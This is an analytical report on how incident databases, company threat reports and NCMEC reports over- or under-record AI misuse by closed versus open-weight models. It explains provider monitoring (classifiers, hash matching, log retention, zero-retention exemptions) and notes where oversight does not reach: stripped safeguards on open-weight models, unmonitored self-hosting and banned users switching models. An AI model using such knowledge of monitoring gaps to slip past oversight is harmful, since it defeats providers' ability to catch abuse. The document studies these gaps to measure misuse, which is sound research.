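# Reporting Bias in Public Records of AI Misuse: Closed and Open-Weight Models

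## Public records of AI misuse and how a case gets into them

The main public records of AI misuse are incident databases and threat reports. Incident databases catalogue harms and near-harms involving AI systems, and most of their material comes from the news. AI companies publish threat reports on misuse they have found, usually on their own services. There is little other evidence of how criminals or propagandists use AI, or which models they use.

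A case gets into either kind of record only if somebody notices it. A company that serves a model to customers can watch what they do with it, but nobody can watch a model that people run on their own machines. Models served by companies may well therefore appear in the records more often than their share of the misuse warrants. No published study has measured this bias directly, so the evidence for and against it is indirect and comes mostly from how the records are produced.

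### Models, misuse and bias

A closed model, such as those behind Claude and Gemini, is available only through a service run by its developer or a licensed partner. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds) anyone can download, run and alter. Examples include Meta's Llama models and the image generator Stable Diffusion.

Whether misuse of an open-weight model enters the public record depends a good deal on how people run the model. A self-hosted model runs on the user's own hardware, so the prompts and outputs can stay there. A hosted model runs on a company's computers, and that company could keep logs and read them. Someone who misuses a hosted open-weight model may therefore be about as likely to be caught as someone who misuses a closed one, if the host looks for misuse. The gap in how visible misuse is is widest between closed models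 and self-hosted ones.

Misuse means the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. The databases also include many accidents and malfunctions, such as robotaxis in floodwater and lawyers filing citations that a chatbot made up, so a count of all incidents is a poor measure of misuse.

Reporting bias is a difference between the record and reality that arises because some cases are more likely than others to be recorded. Detection bias is the part of reporting bias that arises at the start, because people notice some cases more readily than others. Survivorship bias is the reader's error of studying only the cases that passed a filter, here the ones that somebody caught and published, and treating them as if they were all the cases.

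A case from February 2026 illustrates survivorship bias. OpenAI had described misuse of ChatGPT by Chinese officials, and *Chinese Officials Use ChatGPT for Cross-Border Intimidation and Disinformation Campaigns* (OECD, 2026) includes a headline from the Taiwanese outlet NOWnews about an official who treated ChatGPT as a diary. The case suggests that some covert operators write about their work where an American company can read it, but it doesn't show that this is typical. An operator who kept the same diary in a self-hosted model would be missing from the sample, so the sample would also miss any habits common among operators that cautious.

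### The main records

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). Volunteers submit articles and other documents, and human editors decide which describe an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged event of harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. The editors record what public sources allege and do not adjudicate every claim.

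The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, compiles its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) from news coverage. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news intelligence platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and irrelevant material. The models apply these categories broadly. On 1 December 2026, AIM's newest entries included a breach of Canadian government networks, but also a former OpenAI researcher's warning of a collapse in asset prices and a plan to put a data centre into orbit.

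The third catalogue is AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies. AIAAIC describes its repository as an independent, public-interest initiative. The repository covers controversies as well as incidents, so its scope is somewhat wider than the AIID's.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* often appears in lists with these three, but it contains no incidents of its own. It uses a language model to classify the incidents in the AIID by cause, type of harm and severity. The Initiative warns that voluntary reporting leaves the data with some sampling bias, but the classification still gives a useful sense of what the AIID contains. The Initiative finds that about half of the incidents were intentional, and that the most common purpose of the systems involved was making deepfake videos. In an earlier version of the tracker, fraud, scams and targeted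 manipulation made up 329 of the 426 incidents in the category covering malicious use.

Threat reports have no common catalogue. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish them at irregular intervals and in different formats. For example, OpenAI reported on covert influence operations in May 2024, and Anthropic reported in November 2025 on an espionage campaign that AI had largely orchestrated. Each company chooses which cases to report, and there is no overall count to compare with the databases' totals.

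| Record | What goes into it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Submissions, mostly news articles, that human editors review | 1,460 incidents in spring 2026; identification numbers up to 1828 by mid-November |
| AIM | Clusters of news articles that language models sort | About 19,533 incidents and hazards on 1 December 2026 |
| AIAAIC | Published accounts of incidents and controversies | 1,478 entries in a research dataset of 2026 |
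| MIT tracker | AIID incidents, reclassified | 1,600 incidents |
| Threat reports | Cases that a company found and chose to publish | No common count |

The spring figure for the AIID comes from *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), and the AIAAIC figure from *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026). Both the sizes and the growth of the catalogues should be read with caution. AIM held about 17,629 entries in mid-September 2026, according to the OECD's page, so it gained roughly 24 a day over the next eleven weeks. Many of those were forecasts and warnings. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the three catalogues as they stood in early September, removed the hazards and merged the duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents over more than ten years, 6,129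 from AIM and 2,872 from the AIID and AIAAIC together.

There is no agreement on what an entry should be. Wei and Heim (2025) noted in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Their working definition includes both harmful events and near misses.

The records are also not independent of one another. Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and AIM probably draw on largely the same sources. Threat reports also feed into the databases. For example, Reuters wrote a story about OpenAI's February 2026 report, and AIM included that story in an incident. If the same pattern appears in a company's report, the AIID and AIM, it may therefore be one piece of evidence counted three times.

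### Overrepresented relative to what?

The products named in the databases are largely ones that a company runs for its users. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents that the AIID added for May, June and July. The incident titles name ChatGPT repeatedly, and Grok, Gemini and Claude also appear. Allmendinger and colleagues linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. These figures cover malfunctions as well as misuse, and the same researchers caution that records built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

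The claim that closed models are overrepresented compares their share of recorded misuse with some other share, and people who make the claim do not always specify which. Reporting bias proper concerns the comparison with their share of actual misuse, which is the proportion of all frauds, deepfakes and intrusions carried out with AI that involved a closed model. A second comparison is with their share of use. If closed models handle nine-tenths of all the work that people give to AI, they should account for about nine-tenths of recorded misuse, assuming that closed and open-weight models are misused at the same rate and that their misuse is equally visible. A third comparison is with their share of the harm done, and a single entry in the record may represent one embarrassing image or a fraud that ruined thousands of savers. Closed models could be overrepresented in all three senses, but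 showing one does not establish the others, and evidence for one is often irrelevant to another.

Mengesha and colleagues make a related point about incident counts in general. A raw count combines how readily people observe and report incidents, how much people use the systems (exposure, in epidemiology), and how often harm occurs per unit of use. Their example, conversations about suicide and self-harm, mostly involves malfunction rather than misuse, but it shows how differently these factors can change. They asked how often chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in conversations with US users who sought support. The AIID held two matching incidents for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Using OpenAI's published figures and estimates of the number of users, the researchers put the actual number of such conversations at about 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Over the same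 period, all relevant conversations, harmful or not, rose from about 4 million to 12 million. Recorded incidents therefore rose sixfold, while estimated harm rose by a factor of 1.7 and harm per conversation fell by almost half. The estimates are rough and extend one company's data to the whole market, but even an error of a factor of two or three would barely change the contrast between a dozen entries and several million conversations.

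The same researchers are more pessimistic about measuring misuse. They note that attackers don't disclose their activity and that failed attacks go unreported. When they tried their method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could not tell whether the harm per unit of exposure was rising or falling in either case.

These reporting differences matter to the debate over open weights, which concerns whether developers should release powerful models for anyone to download. The named cases mostly involve closed models, but supporters of release can infer that downloadable models add little danger only if open-weight misuse was about as likely to be recorded. Supporters of restrictions can't infer that self-hosted misuse is vast just because it is hard to see, since the record would also be thin if there were little of it.

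Threat reports are also easy to misread. A long list of banned accounts doesn't show that monitoring works, or that abuse happens mainly on closed models, unless readers also have some idea of how many accounts the company missed.

### Six stages between an act and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe how incidents enter a public database as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. The funnel is meant for all AI incidents, so it needs slight adjustment for misuse. Two real cases help to show how it works, the ChatGPT operation that OpenAI reported in February 2026 and a romance scam in Taiwan. Taiwanese prosecutors indicted 57 people for defrauding more than 20,000 victims with the help of voice-changing software, and the scam appeared on the AI Incident Database's front page in November 2026.

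At the detection stage, somebody has to notice the harm. OpenAI could do so because the operators were using its service. The Taiwanese ring had been building fake dating profiles since 2022, and the indictments came in September 2026. The source of discovery, meaning whoever first found the case, can be the provider, a victim, a security researcher, the police or a journalist. When a model is self-hosted, the provider can't be the source, but the others still can. They sometimes find closed-model cases too. SentinelLabs researchers uncovered AkiraBot, a program that used OpenAI's models to write spam tailored to each of at least 80,000 websites. According to the AI Incident Database entry, OpenAI disabled the operators' access key after the disclosure.

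Mengesha and colleagues use "attribution" to mean that someone recognises the harm as an AI failure. Comparing closed and open-weight models also requires someone to identify the model. OpenAI must have known that its customers were using its own models. But the title of the Taiwanese entry mentions only "AI voice-changing software". Most of the fraud cases in Atherton's roundup have similar titles, which mention a deepfake, a cloned voice or an AI-generated image but no model. Even a technically detailed account can omit the model. An AIM entry of 1 December 2026 on attacks on US government agencies and critical infrastructure names five software frameworks that the hackers used to direct AI agents, but not the models that those frameworks ran.

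Next, a record of the harm must exist and survive. A provider's logs are such a record, and they exist before anyone suspects misuse. For a self-hosted model, the only complete log, if there is one, is on the offender's own computer. Investigators may seize that computer, but in most cases they will have to rely on the model's output, such as an audio clip, a fake photograph or a piece of malicious code.

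Disclosure is the step where the record reaches someone who makes it public, and here the advantage of closed models may well shrink or reverse. A provider that finds misuse on its own service can ban the account without publishing anything, whereas public prosecutors announce indictments and security firms win customers by publishing what they find. Governments sometimes withhold information too. Mengesha and colleagues mention incidents connected with terrorism, which authorities suppress for national security reasons.

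A database then has to pick up the report. AIM depends on what its news platform covers, while the AIID depends on what its contributors happen to read and what its editors look for. The roundup for May to July 2026 contains a cluster of incidents from Kosovo because Atherton came across deepfakes around an election there and then worked backwards through the local press. Atherton warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a place or involves a company. The same warning applies to models, since an editor who spent a month looking for incidents involving open-weight image generators would presumably find a cluster of them.

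The last filter is the database's definition of what belongs in it. In the AIID guide, Atherton and McGregor count an event as near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the damage, such as a bank clerk who stops a transfer. If a built-in safeguard prevents the damage, there is usually no near harm and so no incident. Users cannot remove the safeguards on closed services, but anyone with the right skills can strip them out of an open-weight model. This filter works against the suspected bias because the database will tend to exclude attempts that closed models refuse, but may include the same attempts on altered open-weight models, where they will go through.

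Mengesha and colleagues also suggest that acute, dramatic and novel harms reach incident databases most easily, especially when they affect consumers and an English-speaking victim complains loudly. Their example is a US chatbot that produces something shocking, after which the output spreads on social media and the company issues a statement. Slow and diffuse harms to people without resources are seldom recorded. Misuse of a self-hosted model does not fit neatly into either group. A deepfake of a politician is dramatic whichever model produced it, and it may well reach a database, but without the name of the model.

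### Why the chances multiply

Biases at the different stages "compound multiplicatively", as Mengesha and colleagues put it. They multiply because a case has to pass every filter, and each filter acts only on the cases that passed the earlier ones. If people detect one case in five, and someone identifies the model in half of the detected cases, then one case in ten passes both stages. The stages need not be independent, as long as the chance of passing each one is calculated only for cases that passed all the earlier stages.

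Multiplying all the chances gives the inclusion probability, which is the chance that a misuse case enters the public record with its model correctly named. The inclusion ratio is the inclusion probability for closed models divided by that for open-weight models. A ratio of 1 means that cases involving either kind of model are equally likely to be included, and a ratio of 5 means that a closed-model case is five times as likely to be included as an open-weight case.

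The number of closed-model cases one should expect in the record is the true number times their inclusion probability, and likewise for open-weight cases. Dividing one by the other gives

recorded odds = true odds × inclusion ratio

where "odds" means the number of closed-model cases for every open-weight case. The formula is simple arithmetic and assumes nothing about AI. It does leave out cases in which somebody names the wrong model, for instance by writing "ChatGPT" for any chatbot whatever. Those are an additional error, and one that probably favours the famous names.

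The true number of misuse cases is exposure (the amount of use) times the rate of misuse per unit of use. The recorded odds are therefore the product of three ratios, which compare how much people use each kind of model, how often they misuse it per unit of use, and how visible the misuse is. High recorded odds could come from any of the three.

By the formula, if the inclusion ratio stays the same from one year to the next, a doubling of the recorded odds means a doubling of the true odds. Mengesha and colleagues recommend comparing trends for this sort of reason, since biases that stay constant cancel out. The difference in visibility does not cancel out in a comparison between closed and open-weight models at a single date. The ratio is also unlikely to stay constant in years when AI companies are changing how they monitor their services.

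### An invented example

Suppose people commit 1,000 acts of misuse with closed models and 3,000 with open-weight models in one year. These numbers, and those in the table below, are made up to show the arithmetic. Here, "publication" means that a case is both recorded and disclosed, and "capture" means that the database picks up the report and the case falls within its scope.

| | Closed | Open-weight | Closed ÷ open-weight |
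|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.33 |
| Chance of detection | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10 |
| Chance that someone names the model | 0.95 | 0.30 | 3.2 |
| Chance of publication | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| Chance of capture | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Inclusion probability | 0.0152 | 0.0024 | 6.3 |
| Cases in the record | about 15 | about 7 | 2.1 |

In this example, closed models account for 25% of the misuse but 68% of the recorded cases. The publication step favours open-weight cases five to one, assuming that outsiders who find a case are more eager to publish it than companies are. This offsets only part of the effect of the two earlier steps, so someone who looked only at publication would get the direction of the overall bias wrong.

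In the same invented world, the record can underrepresent closed models under the other two versions of the claim, which compare it with use and with harm. If closed models handle 80% of all use, their 68% share of the record is smaller than their share of use, although it is far larger than their share of misuse. If the average closed-model case does ten times as much harm as the average open-weight case, closed models cause 77% of the harm with 25% of the cases, and the record slightly underrepresents them relative to harm.

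If detected cases in which nobody names the model are as likely as the rest to be published and captured, the database will contain about 18 of them, alongside the 22 with a named model. Nearly all of the 18 are open-weight cases, so an analyst who excludes entries marked "unknown" before calculating shares would discard most of the open-weight misuse in the record. Real databases have many such entries. In an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative tracker, the developer was unknown in almost half of all incidents. That figure includes accidents, however, and an unnamed model may just as well be a closed one.

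Someone who has only the record, with its 15 closed-model cases and 7 open-weight ones, doesn't know the inclusion probabilities. If the inclusion ratio were 1, the true share of closed models would be 68%, the same as in the record. For example, 1,000 closed-model cases and about 474 open-weight ones, each with an inclusion probability of 0.0152, would yield the same 15 and 7. A different ratio would imply a different true share.

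| Inclusion ratio | True share of closed models, if the record shows 68% |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81% |
| 1 | 68% |
| 2.1 | 50% |
| 6.3 | 25% |
| 20 | 10% |

Choosing between the rows of this table requires information from outside the record about how many cases go undetected or unpublished for closed and open-weight models. Whether closed models account for most of the misuse depends on whether the ratio is above or below 2.1, and a modest difference in detection could be enough to cross that threshold. Chance adds some uncertainty too, since with only 22 named cases the 68% could easily be off by twenty points either way. Ten times as many entries would cut that margin to about six points but would not help in choosing a row.

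## What misuse a provider can detect, and what it cannot

How many cases of misuse go unnoticed depends on who can see a model's prompts and outputs, and on whether they check them. The developer of a closed model can usually see them, but there are large exceptions.

### How a provider finds misuse

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company learns of suspicious activity on Claude from its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information.

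Providers detect misuse mostly with automatic tools. A classifier is a program that scores a prompt or response for signs of prohibited activity. It can run while the provider processes a request, so the provider doesn't have to store anything. For images, providers can also use hash matching, which computes a short code (a hash) from each file and compares it with a list of hashes from known abuse images. Hash matching misses any abuse image that isn't yet on the list.

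A lot of misuse can't be detected from a single request. One email asking someone to confirm their bank details looks like office work, but several hundred of them to strangers do not. In *Covered Models*, Anthropic says it keeps prompts and responses from its most capable models for at least 30 days because some misuse shows up only across many requests. Account signals, such as sign-up details, payment method and location, add information about who is asking and can link accounts run by the same people.

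When activity looks suspicious, investigators read the text itself to work out what the user was doing and how, because a classifier's score is not enough to tell them. They may then try to attribute the activity, which means identifying the person or group behind the account. Attribution requires account details and often outside information, and Anthropic attempts it only where the evidence allows.

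To ban someone, a provider needs only an account to close and some evidence that its owner broke the rules. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That is about 63,000 a day, so human investigators could have closely examined only a tiny fraction of them.

Tips lead a provider from a known harm back to its logs, but they often arrive late. The Taiwanese romance scam ran for years before prosecutors indicted anyone. If police had then gone to an AI provider that deletes its logs after 30 days, few of the relevant logs would have remained unless the provider had already opened its own investigation.

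### Who can see what

The ways of running a model differ a good deal in how visible misuse is. The table starts with the most visible.

| How people run the model | Who could see misuse | Reason to look |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | The developer | Enforcing its own rules |
| Developer's API | The developer, and the business that built the product | The developer's rules; the business's own liability |
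| Cloud reseller | The reseller, and for some models the developer | The reseller's rules, and sometimes the developer's |
| Closed model with zero data retention | Automated checks, and the customer | The customer's own security |
| Hosted open-weight model | The host | The host's rules, if it enforces any |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | The user | None |

A developer has the most complete records of conversations in its own app. Anthropic routinely keeps the inputs and outputs from its consumer plans, and it scans uploads to its own services for images of child abuse.

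An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to the model. The developer can still monitor those requests, but the customer is often a business with thousands of users, and the developer may not know which of them typed what. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) noted in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that many of a consumer app's guardrails may be absent when people reach the same model through an API. The business then becomes responsible for safety, and they found little or no published research on how well businesses handle it. They also noted that Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for studying conversations, covered users of the app but not businesses on the API. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) likewise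 say that API providers can monitor usage but have a narrow view of what happens downstream.

Cloud resellers put another company between the developer and the user. Amazon Bedrock sells access to Anthropic's closed Claude models and to many others. Until June 2026, prompts and responses on Bedrock stayed inside Amazon's systems, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic then made access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 conditional on sharing that data, which it would keep for 30 days and its staff could review. Older Claude models stayed on their existing terms. How much Anthropic can see of Claude's use on Bedrock therefore depends on which model the customer picked. For models that allow it, Amazon also offers a setting under which it neither stores the data nor shares it with the developer.

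Developers sell a similar arrangement directly, usually called zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that OpenAI's staff cannot review these customers' content, and that the safety systems compatible with the arrangement had until then evaluated each interaction separately. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for zero-retention customers, so it may know that a customer's content was flagged without being able to read it.

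OpenAI and Anthropic have been trying to close this gap. OpenAI is testing a system that looks for patterns across related interactions and sends the company a narrow safety signal without the underlying text, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, can keep the activity data in the customer's own cloud storage. When the system flags something, the alert goes to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. In effect, the customer becomes the one who discovers misuse. A bank has good reason to catch an intruder or a dishonest employee this way, but little reason to tell the public. If the customer is the one misusing the model, the alert goes to the offender.

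Amazon can monitor the open-weight models it hosts in much the same way. Its Bedrock service offers models from Meta and Mistral as well as Claude, and AWS describes its abuse detection as a protection for the whole platform. Other hosts may monitor more closely or not at all. If a customer rents a bare server and installs the model on it, the server company knows who pays the bill but ordinarily can't see the prompts, so for detection this is close to self-hosting.

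When people host a model themselves, no provider can observe how they use it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer can release safety filters with an open-weight model, but users can easily switch them off, and nobody can recall copies of the model once they have spread. OpenAI can monitor ChatGPT and ban its users, but it cannot monitor in the same way what people do with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

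*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) lists several indirect signs that remain: download counts, records of which models derive from which, and the sample images that users post on model-sharing sites. Much of this information is self-reported and easy to falsify, and it disappears when people share a model in private forums. Download counts also don't measure use, since one copy may serve no one or thousands of people. Users' computers and servers sometimes provide better evidence. If police find an image with a model's watermark on a suspect's computer, they can tell which model made it. Researchers can also find self-hosted models on servers whose owners have left them exposed to the internet.

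### Duties and reasons to look

Providers that can see misuse don't always look for it. US law requires companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM), online enticement and child sex trafficking to the CyberTipline, a service of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), but only once they become aware of it. Searching with NCMEC's list of hashes is voluntary, and a host that never looks will seldom become aware of anything. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, 78 companies had chosen to use the list by the end of 2025, while more than 2,000 had registered to make reports. Just over 300 of those reported anything that year, and five of them filed more than three-quarters of all reports. The legal duty doesn't cover fraud, hacking or propaganda, which make up much of the AI misuse in threat reports.

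Commercial incentives can give a provider reasons to look for and disclose misuse, or to underplay it. Anthropic states in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use of its services. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies with the best view of the risks have economic and reputational reasons to underplay them. Some misuse also hurts the provider directly. Anthropic's report covers hacking, fraud and illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs. A developer that releases its model's weights has less to lose from distillation, and so less reason to look for it.

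### Monitored and unmonitored use

Whether misuse can be detected depends mainly on whether anyone monitors the model's use. This only partly corresponds to whether the model is closed or open-weight, since zero-retention customers use closed models with much less oversight and some hosts monitor open-weight ones.

How well the two divides match matters for the inclusion ratio. The chance of detecting misuse of a type of model is an average over monitored and unmonitored misuse:

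chance of detection = *m* × *d*₁ + (1 − *m*) × *d*₂

where *m* is the share of the misuse that takes place under monitoring, *d*₁ is the chance of detection there, and *d*₂ is the chance everywhere else. Suppose that people detect 25% of monitored misuse and 1% of the rest. These numbers are invented, as are the shares that follow. If 80% of closed-model misuse is monitored, the chance of detecting it is about 20%. If only 5% of open-weight misuse is monitored, its chance is about 2%, and closed-model cases are roughly nine times as likely to come to light. But if half of open-weight misuse goes through hosts that monitor, its chance rises to 13% and the advantage of closed models shrinks to about 1.6.

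Nobody has published the real shares, and they probably differ by type of misuse. Tse and colleagues note that serving and adapting the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Many people who misuse those models will presumably need a host, which could catch them. By contrast, Mai and colleagues describe small add-on files that adapt an image model to a particular person or style. People can train these files on consumer hardware from a few pictures. I therefore expect detection bias to be larger for sexual deepfakes than for hacking with the most capable language models, although there will be plenty of exceptions.

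### Who is missing from data on banned accounts

Banned accounts, though numerous, are a sample only of the misuse that a provider could recognise, which may differ from the rest. Malicious code is relatively easy to detect with a classifier trained to spot it. But a propagandist may ask for a newspaper column, or a fraudster for a friendly message in good English, and thousands of honest customers make the same requests. If providers catch hackers more readily than fraudsters, hackers will be overrepresented among banned accounts. Detailed studies narrow the sample further. For example, Anthropic limited its analysis of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity to those with enough detail to assess.

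The total number of bans is also a poor measure of how many people misuse a model. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans may include people who broke its terms in other ways, such as by using Claude from a country where the company doesn't offer it. Some bans are mistakes. Anthropic reports that it reversed 42,000 bans after 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 (about 11%), compared with 1,700 after 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025 (about 3%). These rates are weak evidence of how accurate bans are overall, since innocent users are probably more likely to appeal. But such a large change within a year suggests that enforcement changed or that different people were appealing, and either would make it risky to treat a trend in bans as a trend in misuse.

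A lack of cases can be just as hard to interpret. Only one case in Anthropic's September 2026 report, a distillation case, involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. Anthropic points to the stronger safeguards on those models, which is plausible, and its 30-day logs make it less likely that it missed many cases. However, the report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and Fable 5 came out only in June.

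Bans can also introduce survivorship bias, because people banned from a closed service can carry on with a self-hosted model. If 1,000 people misuse a closed service, the provider bans 400 of them, and 300 of those switch to models on their own computers, the provider sees misuse fall by 40%, while the number of people misusing AI falls by 10%. Closed models then account for two-thirds of the misusers instead of all of them, but if hardly anyone notices the 300 who switched, the public record will still show closed models almost exclusively. Better monitoring could make the record less representative, even as it reduces harm. The provider can't follow the people it bans, so nobody can work out from its figures how many switch.

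### How one company's scan changed a national total

Child protection provides a well-documented parallel for how detection effort can affect a count. NCMEC received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. For 2025, NCMEC initially put the number at more than 1.5 million. Amazon AI Services submitted 1.1 million of those, accounting for roughly three-quarters of the increase.

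Amazon's reports were about training data, not people misusing its models. The company had scanned images and videos from the public web before training its own models on them, and it reported whatever its software matched to known CSAM. It deliberately set the software to flag too much. When people at Amazon later reviewed the 1,098,047 reports, they confirmed 4,376. Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 (99.60%) as false positives. The current version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives the 2025 total as more than 400,000.

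The public had no way of knowing this for months. NCMEC's reporting form had a single checkbox marked "Generative AI", which companies ticked for AI-generated images, for attempts to make them, and for old images found in training data. NCMEC received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, 380,000 of them from Amazon. *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, written by the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn in January 2026, traced how the total spread. The New York Times cited it in a story about a flood of AI-generated images, and the press release for a Senate bill then cited the story. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, called Amazon's volume "an outlier" and said that Amazon had provided almost no information about where the material came from, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's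 investigation.

Even the corrected total is about six times the figure for 2024, so the scan does not explain all of the growth. About 182,000 of the 2025 reports concerned users who possessed AI-generated CSAM, made it or tried to make it, including people who used AI to alter existing images. But more than 200,000 reports contained too little information to establish how anyone had used AI. The 2024 figure is also uncertain. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports that year, and if it ticked the AI box on all of them, those reports made up nearly half of the year's total.

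A provider's choice of detection methods also affects how many reports it files. Anthropic filed 15,079 reports with NCMEC in the first half of 2026. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier for images not on any hash list produced another 2,018. A company relying on hashes alone would have missed those 2,018. Labelling files as AI-generated also takes effort. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 files as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted files had labelled just over 11,000.

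The same reports allow a rough comparison between closed and open-weight models. Excluding Amazon's submissions, OpenAI filed about 75,000 of the roughly 105,000 AI-related reports for the first half of 2025, or 71%. Yet Casper and colleagues describe modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM. One would expect this contrast if a company with logs files reports and nobody has logs for the self-hosted models. The comparison is an imprecise measure of the bias, because OpenAI reports any CSAM or child endangerment it identifies on its platforms, not only images its models made, and may file several reports about the same user.

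## How companies choose which misuse cases to publish

Threat reports are voluntary, unlike reports of child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, and even the most frequent publishers describe only a small part of what they find. What companies choose to publish affects how many closed-model cases reach the public record and whose models those cases involve.

### Three series of threat reports

OpenAI began publishing its series of reports on misuse in February 2024. By October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, or about two a month (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*). The networks were involved in scams, hacking, covert influence operations and authoritarian governments' efforts to control their populations.

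Most of OpenAI's earlier reports collect several cases. The June edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) has ten, and *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, has seven. Since then the company has mostly published shorter pieces on one or two operations. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) appeared in June. In August the company disclosed a scam campaign in the Cambodian town of Poipet, which TechRadar covered in *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, and later that month it published *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). In October it published an announcement about distillation and then *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, on one Russian operation and one Iranian.

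Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026. The August *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) contains ten case studies, including data extortion, the sale of ransomware, and North Koreans who used Claude to fraudulently get and keep remote jobs. The November report covers one espionage campaign. The latest covers activity Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

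Google's series comes from the Google Threat Intelligence Group, its security research team. It started in January 2025 with an analysis of how people misused Gemini, and new editions followed in November 2025 and in February, May, September and November 2026. Google also owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for the victims. The May 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* draws on Mandiant's investigations as well as on activity in Gemini, so it can include attacks that didn't involve a Google model.

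| Report | Cases | Kinds of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | 10 | Social engineering, influence operations, cyber threats |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 7 | Four influence operations, two scams, one attempt to target Americans |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | 2 | Influence operations |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2 | Influence operations |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | 10 | Hacking, malware, several kinds of fraud |
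| Anthropic, November 2025 | 1 | Espionage |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Case studies in seven areas | Hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, distillation |
| Google, May 2026 | Examples grouped by trend | Software exploits, malware, influence operations, attacks on AI systems |

Google's wider view adds cases like one from its May report, in which criminals were planning a mass attack with a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Google's analysts do not believe that the criminals used Gemini, but they have high confidence that some AI model helped, partly because the attack script contained tutorial-style comments and an invented severity score. The case therefore entered the public record without the name of a model. But Google could name the exact Gemini model behind PROMPTSPY, Android malware described in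 the same report, because the malware sends its requests to that model over the internet.

Google's wider view can also reveal self-hosted models. In November 2026 the company described an attack system that its analysts considered the first to run an intrusion from end to end without a human. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the system combined frontier models with locally hosted ones. A developer that looked only at its own logs might have seen some requests to its own model, but not those to the locally hosted models.

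### The effect of choosing notable cases

Anthropic is the most explicit about its choices. It says that its September 2026 report covers the most notable and novel activity it has identified to date, and that these cases "aren't typical misuse". OpenAI is vaguer. Nimmo and colleagues promised case studies from the past quarter, and the stated aim of the June 2026 report is to help others identify and disrupt attempts to manipulate public debate.

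Choosing novel cases makes sense for a publication meant to warn people, but it makes the reports a poor guide to trends. As a type of misuse becomes more common, each new case is less novel and so less likely to be published. A company may publish a case study of the first criminal to run a romance scam with a chatbot but probably not of the fiftieth, so published cases of that type could fall while the real number rises.

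The rule also affects what the cases have in common. Anthropic notes that AI directly executed or orchestrated most of the hacking operations in its September report. This is good evidence that such operations exist and that several kinds of attacker run them, but weak evidence of how often hackers work this way, because the AI's autonomy is one of the things that makes a case notable.

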